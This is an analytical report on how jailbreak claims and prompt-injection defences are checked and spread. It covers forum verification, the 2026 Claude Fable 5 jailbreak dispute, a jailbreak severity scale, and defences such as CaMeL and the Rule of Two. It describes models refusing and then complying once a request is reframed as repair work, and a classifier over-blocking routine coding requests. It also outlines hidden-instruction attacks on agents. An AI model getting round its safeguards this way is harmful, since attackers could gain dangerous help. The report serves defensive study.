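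Other claims are true when someone posts them and false a month later. Most of Zhu's 28 jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's current classifiers, although many came from people attacking the company's live safeguards. Old forum threads rarely include a warning that a method may have stopped working. Expired methods may partly explain the very low success rates that Gasmi and colleagues measured for community prompts in 2025, but the researchers tested the prompts, not the posters' claims about them.

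The label "jailbreak" is often wrong. Piet and colleagues sorted collected prompts by hand and found harmful requests with no jailbreak attached, harmless or borderline prompts, and notes telling readers how to use a prompt. Criminal markets also carry false advertising. Kriminal's operators denied relying on a jailbreak, but ThreatDown concluded that they did.

### How communities check claims

Forum users do check one another, mainly in four ways.

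| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Replies from people who tried the method | Methods that fail for nearly everyone | People who failed and said nothing, wrong answers, differences between model versions |
| Votes | Prompts that most visitors reject | Whether the voters tried the prompt, and whether it still works |
| Shared logs of whole conversations | Cropped screenshots and missing context | Earlier failed attempts, hidden settings, wrong answers |
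| Reputation | Accounts that repeatedly make things up | Honest mistakes by trusted people, good finds by newcomers |

Replies are the most useful of these, but they over-represent success. If 50 people try a method that works for one in five, ten succeed and 40 fail. If half of those who succeed write a reply, but only one in ten of those who fail, readers see five reports of success and four of failure, and the method seems to work more often than not.

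A popular prompt can stay near the top of a site's rankings after it has stopped working. JailbreakChat vetted submissions briefly, then listed them by upvotes minus downvotes. Users could change their votes later, but those who had moved on to newer prompts had little reason to return and do so.

None of the four checks works well for dangerous answers. Few forum members have the expertise to judge them, and a responsible poster who blurs the harmful part of a screenshot also removes the evidence. In practice, the community mostly confirms that a model didn't refuse.

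Testing whether a method works on other requests is easier. Piet and colleagues built a program that removes the original request from a suspected jailbreak, inserts ten others and checks the replies. It counts the prompt as universal if the harmful replies fall into at least five categories of harm. Forum users could do something similar by hand with harmless questions that a model normally refuses, but a post seldom covers more than one or two requests.

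### Papers and companies by the same standard

Peer review has some of the same gaps, because referees mostly judge an attack from the paper and rarely rerun it. Souly and colleagues found that jailbreaks usually scored well below what the papers introducing them had reported.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine well-cited jailbreak studies and argue that many of their comparisons don't support their conclusions. They say two success rates can be compared only if both concern the same thing and each measures it accurately. They liken breaking the first condition to comparing two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one. Jailbreak studies do much the same when they compare one method's result from a single try with another's best result from many.

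Nguyen and colleagues produced an example of this. On one model, a rewriting attack beat a fictional-story attack by 32 percentage points. When they limited both attacks to five answers per request, the rewriting attack fell 50 points behind. They had also changed how the rewriting attack searched, so the limit may not explain the whole reversal.

Papers are easier to check than forum posts because they usually include enough information for readers to catch mistakes. Readers can find the swapped percentages in *A Coin Flip for Safety* by redoing the arithmetic, and anyone with the saved answers can score them again, but a cropped screenshot allows neither check.

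Developers are in the best position to check a jailbreak because they know which version was running, can repeat the attack and can often see what the account did. But they also have reasons to play down a flaw, since admitting it can drive away customers or attract regulators. A company might mislead even with a true statement, for instance by saying that its classifiers now block a jailbreak without mentioning whether the earlier answers were correct or whether a small change would restore the attack. Mistakes also happen without any such motive, as when Bugcrowd rejected a valid report from PromptArmor.

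A company's statement deserves more weight when it goes against the company's interest. Anthropic gained little commercially by reporting that its best models stay accurate when jailbroken. Zhu and colleagues also advise developers not to assume that jailbreaking makes a model less capable when arguing that the model is safe. Outsiders would still need to repeat the work on other companies' models.

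Bounty programmes check a claim before paying for it. One of them, 0DIN, scores jailbreaks from 0 to 100 by how much prohibited content the model produces (Thal, 2026, *JEF Framework Expansion*). This is stricter than counting non-refusals, though the content may still be wrong or useless.

### The error rate nobody has measured

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have measured what share of forum posts about jailbreaks are accurate. The re-tests of attacks from papers can't provide that figure, because researchers chose well-known attacks and often ran them on old models.

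A sound study would need a random sample of posts, collected as they appear to include those that posters later delete. About 400 posts would be enough to estimate the overall error rate to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. Before testing, the researchers would record what each post claims, including the model version and the kind of request. They would then need to test each claim within days, in the same product and with the original wording, because a later failure could mean that the developer had since blocked the method.

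Each test would need a fixed number of tries and a control that sends the same requests equally often without the jailbreak. Otherwise researchers would make the same mistake as hobbyists and credit the jailbreak's wording for lucky successes. People should also label a sample of the answers that the automatic judge rejected. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* saw only answers the judge had accepted, so their work can't show how many real successes it missed.

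The researchers could measure correctness with harmless questions that have known answers, as in the work on the jailbreak tax. This assumes that a jailbreak reduces accuracy about as much on dangerous questions as on harmless ones, which Zhu and colleagues also had to assume. Measuring capability gain would need a separate experiment comparing people who have the jailbroken model with people who have only ordinary tools. To find out whether forums are less accurate than papers or company statements, the researchers would have to run the same tests on a random sample of papers and statements.

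## What did the dispute over Claude Fable 5 show about judging a jailbreak?

Within three days of releasing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic faced two reports that someone had got past the model's safeguards. One came from Pliny the Prompter, also known as Pliny the Liberator, who posted screenshots on X. The other came from Amazon researchers and reached the White House. The US government responded with export controls that took the model offline for almost three weeks. Anthropic disputed the seriousness of both reports, and there was no agreed method for deciding who was right.

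### Pliny's posts

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public on Tuesday 9 June. On the same day, it released Mythos 5 only to partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. The two share one underlying model, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a sensitive request about cybersecurity or biology, the request goes to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8.

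Pliny announced a bypass the next day. The post's address, shared by a reader of Bruce Schneier's blog, encodes a timestamp of about 18:27 Universal Time on 10 June. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny claimed to have used several AI agents together to obtain useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. The evidence was screenshots and a text that Pliny said was Fable 5's system prompt.

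Anthropic told SecurityWeek that Pliny had not jailbroken its safety systems. It said some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5, and the rest contained only general information from public sources. Pliny had got the model to continue after it refused, which the company called a long-standing weakness of nearly all language models. The classifiers run separately from the model, so getting past a refusal doesn't switch them off. Anthropic also reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had bypassed the classifiers to get dangerous material.

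The handover to Opus 4.8 may explain the outputs from another model. If a classifier redirected a request, a screenshot of a Fable 5 conversation could show a real answer generated by Opus 4.8. This is only a guess, but a screenshot alone couldn't rule it out.

In its reply, Anthropic used a narrow definition, in which a true jailbreak must defeat the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something very dangerous. Under the usual definition, getting any output that the developer meant to block is a jailbreak, even if the same facts are in an encyclopedia. By 30 June Anthropic was using a broader definition itself. It described the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by then as "minor", meaning that they only got answers to requests it blocks as a precaution. That presumably includes Pliny's, if the company counted them at all.

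Outsiders had to judge the jailbreak from selected screenshots and Anthropic's summary, because only Anthropic has the logs and only Pliny has the full conversations. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* noted that Anthropic hadn't confirmed that the system prompt was genuine. Even a genuine one would have proved little about danger, since Anthropic publishes its system prompts and doesn't try to stop people extracting them.

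### Amazon's report and the shutdown

Amazon's report isn't public. The most detailed description comes from Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, whom Anthropic asked to review the report. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that she appears to be the only outside expert who has read it. The researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but it complied when they presented the task as ordinary repair work. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

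Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government then cited a national security threat, without describing it, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

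The formal order arrived at 5:21 that afternoon, Washington time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order barred every foreign national from both models, including those in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

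The order gave no details of the concern, and the public learned the government's case mostly from officials' remarks. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused, according to The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic's Fable 5*. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by moving to fix the flaw or pausing access.

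According to The Executive Brief, Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Proof of such use would have been the strongest argument for the order, but Semafor's sources were unnamed and it was unclear what evidence they had.

Anthropic replied that a narrow potential jailbreak was no reason to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users. It argued that applying that standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases by leading developers.

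### What weaker models could do

Anthropic's best evidence was a comparison with other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and Anthropic found that all eight other models it tested could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. An attacker would therefore have gained little from the particular answers in Amazon's report.

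Moussouris went further and denied that the behaviour was a bypass. People who defend software need a model to find flaws, repair them and test the repairs, and in her view no developer can remove that ability without making the model worse at defence. But Kahn (2026) notes in *'Fix this code'* that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use a repair request to search for flaws.

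About 100 security professionals had signed an open letter against the controls by 15 June. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues hadn't read Amazon's report when they signed. Their letter is good evidence of how much they value such models for their work, but it isn't evidence of what the researchers found.

The comparison with weaker models is also limited. The researchers tested known flaws and flaws they had planted themselves, and if weak models can find all of them, the test can't show how much more the strongest model would find in harder code. Anthropic said the technique exposed none of the capabilities unique to Mythos, but its published comparison covers only the vulnerabilities in the report. Anthropic judged the jailbreak by the answers the researchers had obtained, while the government seems to have judged it by what the model might do next. An administration official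 told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they fell short of the bar Mythos had set. On this view, an easy way past the safeguards of an exceptionally capable model is alarming even if the first people to use it did nothing remarkable.

The descriptions of the report also differ. Anthropic mentioned only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities on 12 June and did not describe the exploit code until 30 June. Moussouris described scripts that test repairs. These may be the same as the exploit code, because testing a repair often means trying to trigger the flaw.

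To resolve the dispute, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. According to the law firm Steptoe, the model could return on condition that Anthropic search for weaknesses in its own security, tell the government about misuse and consult it on later releases.

Anthropic admitted that the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris complained in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that defenders ended up working with Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic had trained the classifier to stop the model from finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find, which the company counts as "low-risk dual use" in the categories it published after the relaunch.

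### How other people retold the story

In late June, *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (Schneier, 2026), a two-sentence post, stated as fact that someone had bypassed the restrictions meant to prevent cyberattacks. Anthropic had disputed Pliny's claim well before then. The post names neither Pliny nor Amazon. Several readers took it to be about Pliny, while another alluded to the 90-minute deadline, which was part of the Amazon story. Anyone who relied on that page could easily have concluded that Pliny's screenshots caused the shutdown. One commenter asked what the bypass meant in practice if it took all of Pliny's tools and years of experience.

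More careful accounts also changed details. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes reports that researchers at Amazon "and several other companies" had jailbroken Fable 5. Axios had reported only that other companies called officials, which they could have done without testing anything. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* states that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's testing body for AI, verified the 99% figure. Anthropic had written that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong, which is a broader and vaguer endorsement.

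The word "jailbreak" also caused confusion. A photo caption in Kahn's article says Moussouris found that "the jailbreak was easy", but the article quotes her denying that it was a bypass. Readers who saw only the caption would have thought she accepted the government's description.

Willison (2026) first quoted Moussouris secondhand from The Atlantic, then linked to her post a little later and admitted that it should have been the source from the start. Readers could then check Moussouris's views in her own post, but nobody outside a small circle could read Amazon's report.

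### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

After the relaunch, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for rating jailbreaks that unlock cyberattack capabilities. It had been developing the scale with Glasswing partners, who include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 (None or Informational) through Low, Medium and High to CJS-4 (Critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

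The assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Question | What gives a high score | What gives a low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts | Output that other available tools can match, or that needs an expert to sort good from bad |
| Breadth | On how many kinds of target or task does it work? | Many different tasks | A single vulnerability |
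| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill turn the known technique into an attack? | It works within a try or two and the model does most of the work | Skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | It is public, or so simple that it might as well be | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential |

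Ease of weaponization is about skill with language models, while capability gain is about skill in cyberattacks. A jailbreak could therefore be very easy to use without giving an experienced attacker any new information.

Let *G*, *B*, *W* and *D* be the four scores, in the order of the table. If *G* = 0, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or famous it is. Otherwise the sum

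*G* + *B* + *W* + *D*

determines a provisional level. The assessor may raise that level but can't lower it. Reasons to raise it include a single output that is dangerous by itself, a weakness that will take a long time to repair, and a combination with other unrepaired jailbreaks.

Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a flaw in the widely used logging software Log4j that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell at that time, before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been large, because attackers could have used an unknown flaw in a huge number of systems. The assessor would then have scored the other three axes and added up the results.

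If someone jailbroke a present-day model and it found the same flaw, the capability gain would be zero, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell, and the jailbreak would be CJS-0. The model would have done the same thing in both cases, but other tools have improved since the first. A jailbreak's level can therefore fall when someone reassesses it years later. The rule against lowering a level presumably applies only within one assessment, because it would otherwise contradict this example.

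Scoring stops if a jailbreak gives no capability gain, so the line between no gain and a slight gain is very important. A broad, easy and public jailbreak with no gain is rated CJS-0. If the assessor finds even a slight gain, the jailbreak's high scores on the other three axes all count, and the level could jump.

Anthropic and the government would probably have disagreed about this in June. Amazon's technique was simple to use and easy to find. The gain was zero or close to it if the right comparison is between Fable 5's answers and those of weaker models. But if the technique could have given access to more of the underlying model's ability, the gain was positive and the other axes would have raised the level. The scale shows where the two sides disagree, but someone would still have to run the technique on harder code to find out who was right.

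### Posting a jailbreak makes it more severe

On this scale, a forum post can make a jailbreak more severe even if the technique hasn't improved. Suppose a specialist spends two months finding a jailbreak with a real capability gain and reports it to the developer in confidence. Its discoverability score is 0. If the specialist then posts the full method on Reddit, that score rises to the maximum. The other three scores stay the same, but the total increases, which may move the jailbreak up a level.

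The effect depends on what the finder publishes. Screenshots of answers show that a method exists without revealing it, so publishing them should raise discoverability much less than publishing the method. A finder can also announce a success and withhold the method, as Pliny did in July 2026. Secrecy makes little difference for a trick as simple as the one in Amazon's report, because other people would soon find it by chance.

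Many jailbreaks on public boards would still score CJS-0 even after going viral. A role-play prompt that gets a model to explain something from a textbook provides no capability gain, so scoring stops before discoverability is considered. Older jailbreaks may also become less severe as publicly available tools catch up with what the jailbroken model could do.

Anthropic proposes to use the scale to decide how to respond to new jailbreaks, with the fastest response for the most severe. This gives a finder who thinks a company is too slow an incentive to publish the method, since publishing could raise its severity level and get quicker attention. It would also give the method to attackers, which is the harm the discoverability axis is supposed to measure.

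### Developers grading their own flaws

Resilient Cyber compares AI developers owning a scale to software vendors maintaining their own system for scoring vulnerabilities. Users might doubt a low score from a company with a product to sell. The rule against lowering a level offers some protection, but it applies only after the company has judged the capability gain, so it doesn't help if the company wrongly scores that gain as zero.

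Pressure can also lead a developer to accept a higher severity rating than it believes is right, if it is trying to get its product back on the market. After the shutdown, Anthropic blocked a behaviour that it considered low-risk, although doing so had some downsides for ordinary users.

The newsletter's writer would prefer an independent body to maintain the scale, such as OWASP, a software security non-profit. OWASP is developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws, AIVSS, which had reached version 0.8. Its founding members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, as well as US government agencies, a bank and a university. The writer discloses being a founding member too, so the recommendation isn't neutral, but the point about credibility doesn't depend on choosing OWASP.

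The newsletter also criticises the four axes for not covering what the model can access. A jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot is very different from the same jailbreak of an agent that can change a company's live systems. CVSS, the severity scale for ordinary software flaws, has a similar weakness. It measures how bad a flaw could be in theory, and organisations often used the score alone to decide what to repair first.

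CNAS proposes that the government assess jailbreaks. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and rate it on four axes. Universality, unlocks and diffusion roughly match breadth, capability gain and discoverability. The fourth, depth, measures whether the jailbreak works for a single reply, a longer conversation or an agent's extended task. This would remove the developer's conflict of interest, but a government already in a dispute with the developer might not look impartial either. Axios describes the Fable 5 episode as part of a long-running battle between the administration and Anthropic.

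The scoring system in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives more weight to a jailbreak that works on models from many vendors. The CJS scale has no axis for that. Two honest assessors using different scales could therefore rank the same two jailbreaks in opposite orders.

None of these criticisms appears to have led to a published revision. Anthropic still called the scale an early draft in a copy of its page from 22 November 2026, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December.

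### GPT-5.6 Sol

While Fable 5 was offline, OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests in every round of testing, often within hours. Some kept working throughout long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and they appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. According to OpenAI, the testers could see the exact policy wording, the reasoning of the system that checks answers and the classifiers' verdicts as they worked. An ordinary attacker can't see any of these, so may need longer to find a jailbreak.

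OpenAI reproduced the reported jailbreaks and took measures against them before launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI's automated testing shows how harmful such a jailbreak could be without the other safeguards. On CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.6% normally and 83.0% under OpenAI's own best universal jailbreak with safeguards off. With safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks at first and on none after further changes.

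OpenAI limited the first release on 26 June at the government's request, as AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reported. The public release followed about two weeks later, according to *AISN #77*, and the government didn't impose export controls on it.

| | Pliny's posts | Amazon's report | AISI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Fable 5, though Anthropic says another model wrote some outputs | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
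| When it came to light | The day after release | Within three days of release | Before public release |
| Breadth | Several subjects claimed | Narrow, according to Anthropic | Universal for cybersecurity |
| Public evidence | Screenshots | Summaries by Anthropic and Moussouris | OpenAI's summary |
| Developer's response | Disputed that it was a jailbreak of its safety systems | Disputed its severity, then blocked the technique | Reproduced and mitigated the reported jailbreaks |
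| US government's response | None known | Export controls for 18 days | Limited first release |

On breadth alone, AISI's findings were more serious than Amazon's, but Amazon's led to the harsher response. OpenAI says breadth matters because a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and needing a new jailbreak for each one would make the attack slow and expensive.

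One possible reason is that the models differed. In *GPT-5.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz judged Sol a substantial improvement on GPT-5.5 but still short of Mythos, which the government had treated as its bar for a national security threat. OpenAI could also work on the reported jailbreaks before the public had the model. It accepted a limited release too, whereas officials complained that Anthropic wouldn't pause. All three differences favoured OpenAI, so comparing the two cases can't show which one mattered most.

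CNAS, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that AISI had also built a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic maintained that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. The company had told the government about the planned launch several times, and a source close to the company told Axios that the government didn't object. Officials had evidently been willing to accept some risk of jailbreaks at launch, but there was no public standard for how severe a new one had to be before they would shut a model down.

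## Does advice on defence travel as well as news of attacks?

Anthropic and OpenAI can change a model's safeguards when someone reports a jailbreak, but a company that builds an email assistant on their models usually can't. Its programmers control only what the assistant reads, what it may do and when it has to ask for approval. Blogs and social media carry a lot of advice on these choices, and some of it has travelled quickly, in one case from an X thread to British government guidance in 79 days. Finding out whether a defence works is much harder than sharing it, and many published claims of success have turned out to be wrong.

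### Five common kinds of advice

A library might use an AI assistant to answer borrowers' emails, renew loans and waive fines. A borrower could send it an email with a hidden instruction to waive all their fines. Programmers commonly recommend five kinds of defence against a prompt injection like this.

| Advice | Aim | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Add wording to the system prompt | Tell the model never to waive a fine because an email says so | The model may follow the email anyway |
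| Mark untrusted text | Show the model where the borrower's email begins and ends | The marks are only more text, and nothing forces the model to respect them |
| Filter inputs and outputs | Block suspicious emails and replies | Attackers rephrase, and the filter also blocks some harmless messages |
| Limit what the agent may do | Let the assistant renew loans but not waive fines | The assistant becomes less useful, and the remaining permissions may still allow some harm |
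| Require human approval | Have a librarian confirm each waiver | Busy people approve requests without reading them |

Wording, marking and filtering are meant to stop attackers from fooling the model. Limits and approval reduce the damage when one succeeds. David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) puts more weight on limits that ordinary software enforces, but doesn't dismiss marking. Microsoft found that marking can make injection harder, and even simple tags around outside text can help. Lists of forbidden phrases are a worse idea, because attackers can rephrase an instruction endlessly.

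In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) predicted that users asked to approve an assistant's actions would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. He was also nervous about software that approves low-risk actions automatically, since attackers look for the cases it misjudges. Products have moved towards automatic approval anyway. In 2026 Willison noted that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, now defaulted on several plans to "auto mode", which interrupts the user for approval less often.

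### From a blog post to CaMeL

Willison's 2023 post proposed using two language models. A privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools, for example to send email. A quarantined model reads text from outsiders and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes messages between them. If a user asks for a summary of their latest email, the system works like this:

1. The controller passes the request to the privileged model, which asks for the email.
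2. The controller fetches the email and stores it under a label. The privileged model sees only the label.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of whatever the label stands for, and the controller gives the email to the quarantined model.
4. The controller stores the summary under a second label and tells the privileged model that it is ready.
5. The privileged model asks the controller to display the summary. The user reads it, but the privileged model never does.

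A hidden instruction in the email could distort the summary, but it couldn't make the assistant delete anything, because the only model that read the email has no tools. The controller may show the quarantined model's answer to the privileged model only if it can verify that answer, for example when the answer is a choice from a fixed list of categories.

Willison called the solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that lets untrusted text through would undo the protection. A distorted summary could also persuade users to hand over private data themselves.

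In March 2025, 23 months later, Google DeepMind released a paper on its CaMeL system. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that the paper revealed a flaw in his design. For example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps without reading the notes, but the quarantined model has to extract the address. Hidden text in the notes could make it return the attacker's address. The assistant would then follow the correct plan but send the document to the attacker.

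In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python. Special software runs the program and tracks where each value came from. An address extracted from an email counts as untrusted because the email is untrusted. Before sending anything, the software checks the address against a policy. It can send to a known address immediately and prompt the user about an unknown one. The quarantined model can still return the wrong address, but ordinary code determines whether the assistant may use it.

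In a passage that Willison quotes, the CaMeL paper refers to "the Dual LLM pattern theoretically described by Willison (2023)" and calls it a significant step forward. CaMeL also keeps the names "privileged" and "quarantined", so the researchers are very unlikely to have arrived at the design independently. Willison hadn't known about the flaw until he read the paper, almost two years after he made his idea public. This suggests that even a widely read defence can go a long time without anyone publicising its weak points.

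CaMeL doesn't solve prompt injection either, as its paper acknowledges. Someone has to write and maintain the policies, and users may tire of approving exceptions. Tallam and Miller (2025) add in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that the system treats whatever the user types as trusted and that running two models makes it slower.

Tallam and Miller's response also shows how details get lost. Its reference for CaMeL gives the title of a different paper, on poisoning training data, and the web address of a third. They recommend checking users' requests for phrases typical of attacks, but later call keyword filters brittle.

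*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025), by a group that included some of CaMeL's authors, takes a more general approach. It argues that general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable security guarantees, so developers should restrict what each agent can do. It applies its patterns to ten kinds of agent, from simple assistants to software engineering agents.

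### From the lethal trifecta to the Rule of Two

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, published on 16 June 2025, Willison (2025) reduced data theft to three ingredients: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An attacker can trick an agent that has all three into sending them private data. If any one is missing, the theft fails, because the agent has nothing to steal, never reads the attacker's instruction or can't deliver the data.

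Willison listed 17 cases in which researchers had reported this kind of flaw in a product. The companies fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. But people increasingly use tools from different suppliers together, and no single company can fix a flaw that the combination creates. He advised these users to avoid combining all three ingredients.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) followed 137 days later, on 31 October. Under this rule, an agent should have at most two of three properties within one session:

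- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent should not act without a person's approval or another reliable check. Meta gives three hypothetical examples of how to apply the rule.

| Agent | What the developer restricts | How |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | Changes and communication | A person confirms each booking or payment, and the agent opens only web addresses from trusted sources |
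| Web researcher | Private data | The browser runs in isolation, without the user's logged-in accounts |
| Internal coding agent | Untrustworthy inputs | A filter checks who wrote each piece of material before the agent reads it |

An agent can also switch during a session. It might search the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

Meta's third property is broader than Willison's. An agent that can't send data out may still delete files or buy something, so the Rule of Two also covers damage other than theft. However, the travel assistant complies only because a person confirms its actions, and Meta admits that users may do this blindly. The rule also doesn't cover some harms, such as spam, which an agent with no private data could still send.

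Meta names two inspirations for its rule, a similarly named policy for the Chromium browser project and Willison's "lethal trifecta". *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a practitioner's blog commentary under the same title, welcomed the rule the day after Meta published it with the words "Hard boundaries becoming popular!" Willison covered it a day later in *New prompt injection papers* (2025). McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, has since used both the rule and the trifecta in advice to corporate security teams.

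The trifecta probably spread faster than the two-model design because it is a short rule that anyone can repeat, while CaMeL required researchers to build and test a system. But both ideas came from an unusually well-known blogger, so we can't tell from them how far a good suggestion from an unknown Reddit user would spread.

### How 12 published defences held up

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, ranging from prompt wording to extra training. The group included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. When attackers adapted to each defence, the success rate exceeded 90% for most of the defences.

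Two of the defences closely resemble advice that programmers give each other. One marks parts of the text so the model can tell the user's request from untrusted material, and the other repeats the request after that material. Attacks from a standard set succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences.

The original claims may have been honest. Researchers often test defences on fixed lists of old attacks, or with automated attacks not adapted to the defence. Such tests don't show how well a defence withstands attacks designed to beat it, and neither does a collection of old forum prompts, however large.

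Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and tested each defence alone. Their results therefore don't show how well several defences would work together, or whether a defence would stop someone who gives up after ten minutes. They also warn against using the rates to rank the defences, because the tests differed.

### Is an attack easier to check than a defence?

Someone who reads about a new attack can try it within minutes, and one success proves that it can work. Testing can't prove that a defence works, however many attacks fail, because someone may later invent a better one. This could explain why news of attacks would spread more accurately than advice on defence.

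If the library's programmer tries 100 known attacks and all of them fail, the assistant may still be vulnerable, because attackers look for attacks that work, and those may be nothing like the 100 tested. If the 100 were a random sample of the attacks the assistant will face, the programmer could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% succeed, since 0.97^100 is just under 0.05.

Even an accurate success rate can mislead. Willison distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker has a 51% chance of at least one success in 14 attempts and a 95% chance in 59. Real attackers can do better by learning from their failures, but repeated failures also give the defender a chance to notice them, which is why David C recommends recording failed attempts to use tools.

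Steve Wilson, who started the best-known list of security risks for AI applications, made a related point to the security company ReversingLabs. A programmer can get a yes or no answer on whether a database is vulnerable to SQL injection, but with a language model the question is how vulnerable it is and in what ways. Readers therefore learn less from a forum reply that a defence "works for me" than from a reply that an attack worked.

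The success of a jailbreak can be hard to check, because forum users often can't tell whether the jailbroken model's answer is correct. Prompt injections are easier to judge. For example, a library can see whether its assistant waived a fine.

Second, whether a defence works is sometimes a yes-or-no question. If the assistant has no permission to waive fines, no email can make it waive one, however it is worded. A programmer still has to find every permission that matters, and routes for sending data out are easy to miss. Willison warned in 2023 that displaying an image from an outside website could be enough to send data out. But the programmer can do this by checking the assistant's finite set of functions, without having to guess every sentence an attacker might write.

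The argument is therefore convincing for wording, marking and filtering, but much weaker for limits that ordinary software enforces. The results from Nasr and colleagues fit the argument, but they come from research papers, so they can't show how often forum users give bad advice on defence.

### How OWASP and the NCSC caught up

The software security non-profit OWASP publishes the Top 10 for LLM Applications, which Wilson started informally. In O'Reilly's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, Wilson recalls collecting research papers and blogs in spring 2023, summarising them with ChatGPT and asking it to draft a list modelled on OWASP's existing one for web applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future* reports that he wrote version 0.1 alone over a weekend, and that OWASP approved the project in May. Over 100 people then contributed, and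 OWASP invited anyone to suggest changes on GitHub or join its Slack channel.

The early drafts show how quickly advice could improve. In version 0.5, dated 1 July, OWASP (2023) recommended limiting the model's privileges, separating untrusted content, asking users to approve actions and filtering out malicious prompts. In version 0.9 (OWASP, 2023), the section on prompt injection no longer listed filtering as a defence. It said there was no fully reliable way to prevent an attack within the model and recommended controls outside it. Both drafts cited personal blogs, and the later one added a security company's post on limiting damage through design.

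Version 0.9 also contained a mistake, at least by Willison's definition. It described direct prompt injection as "also known as 'jailbreaking'". Willison argues that this confusion matters in practice because developers who think prompt injection only makes a chatbot say something embarrassing tend to dismiss it as the model company's problem.

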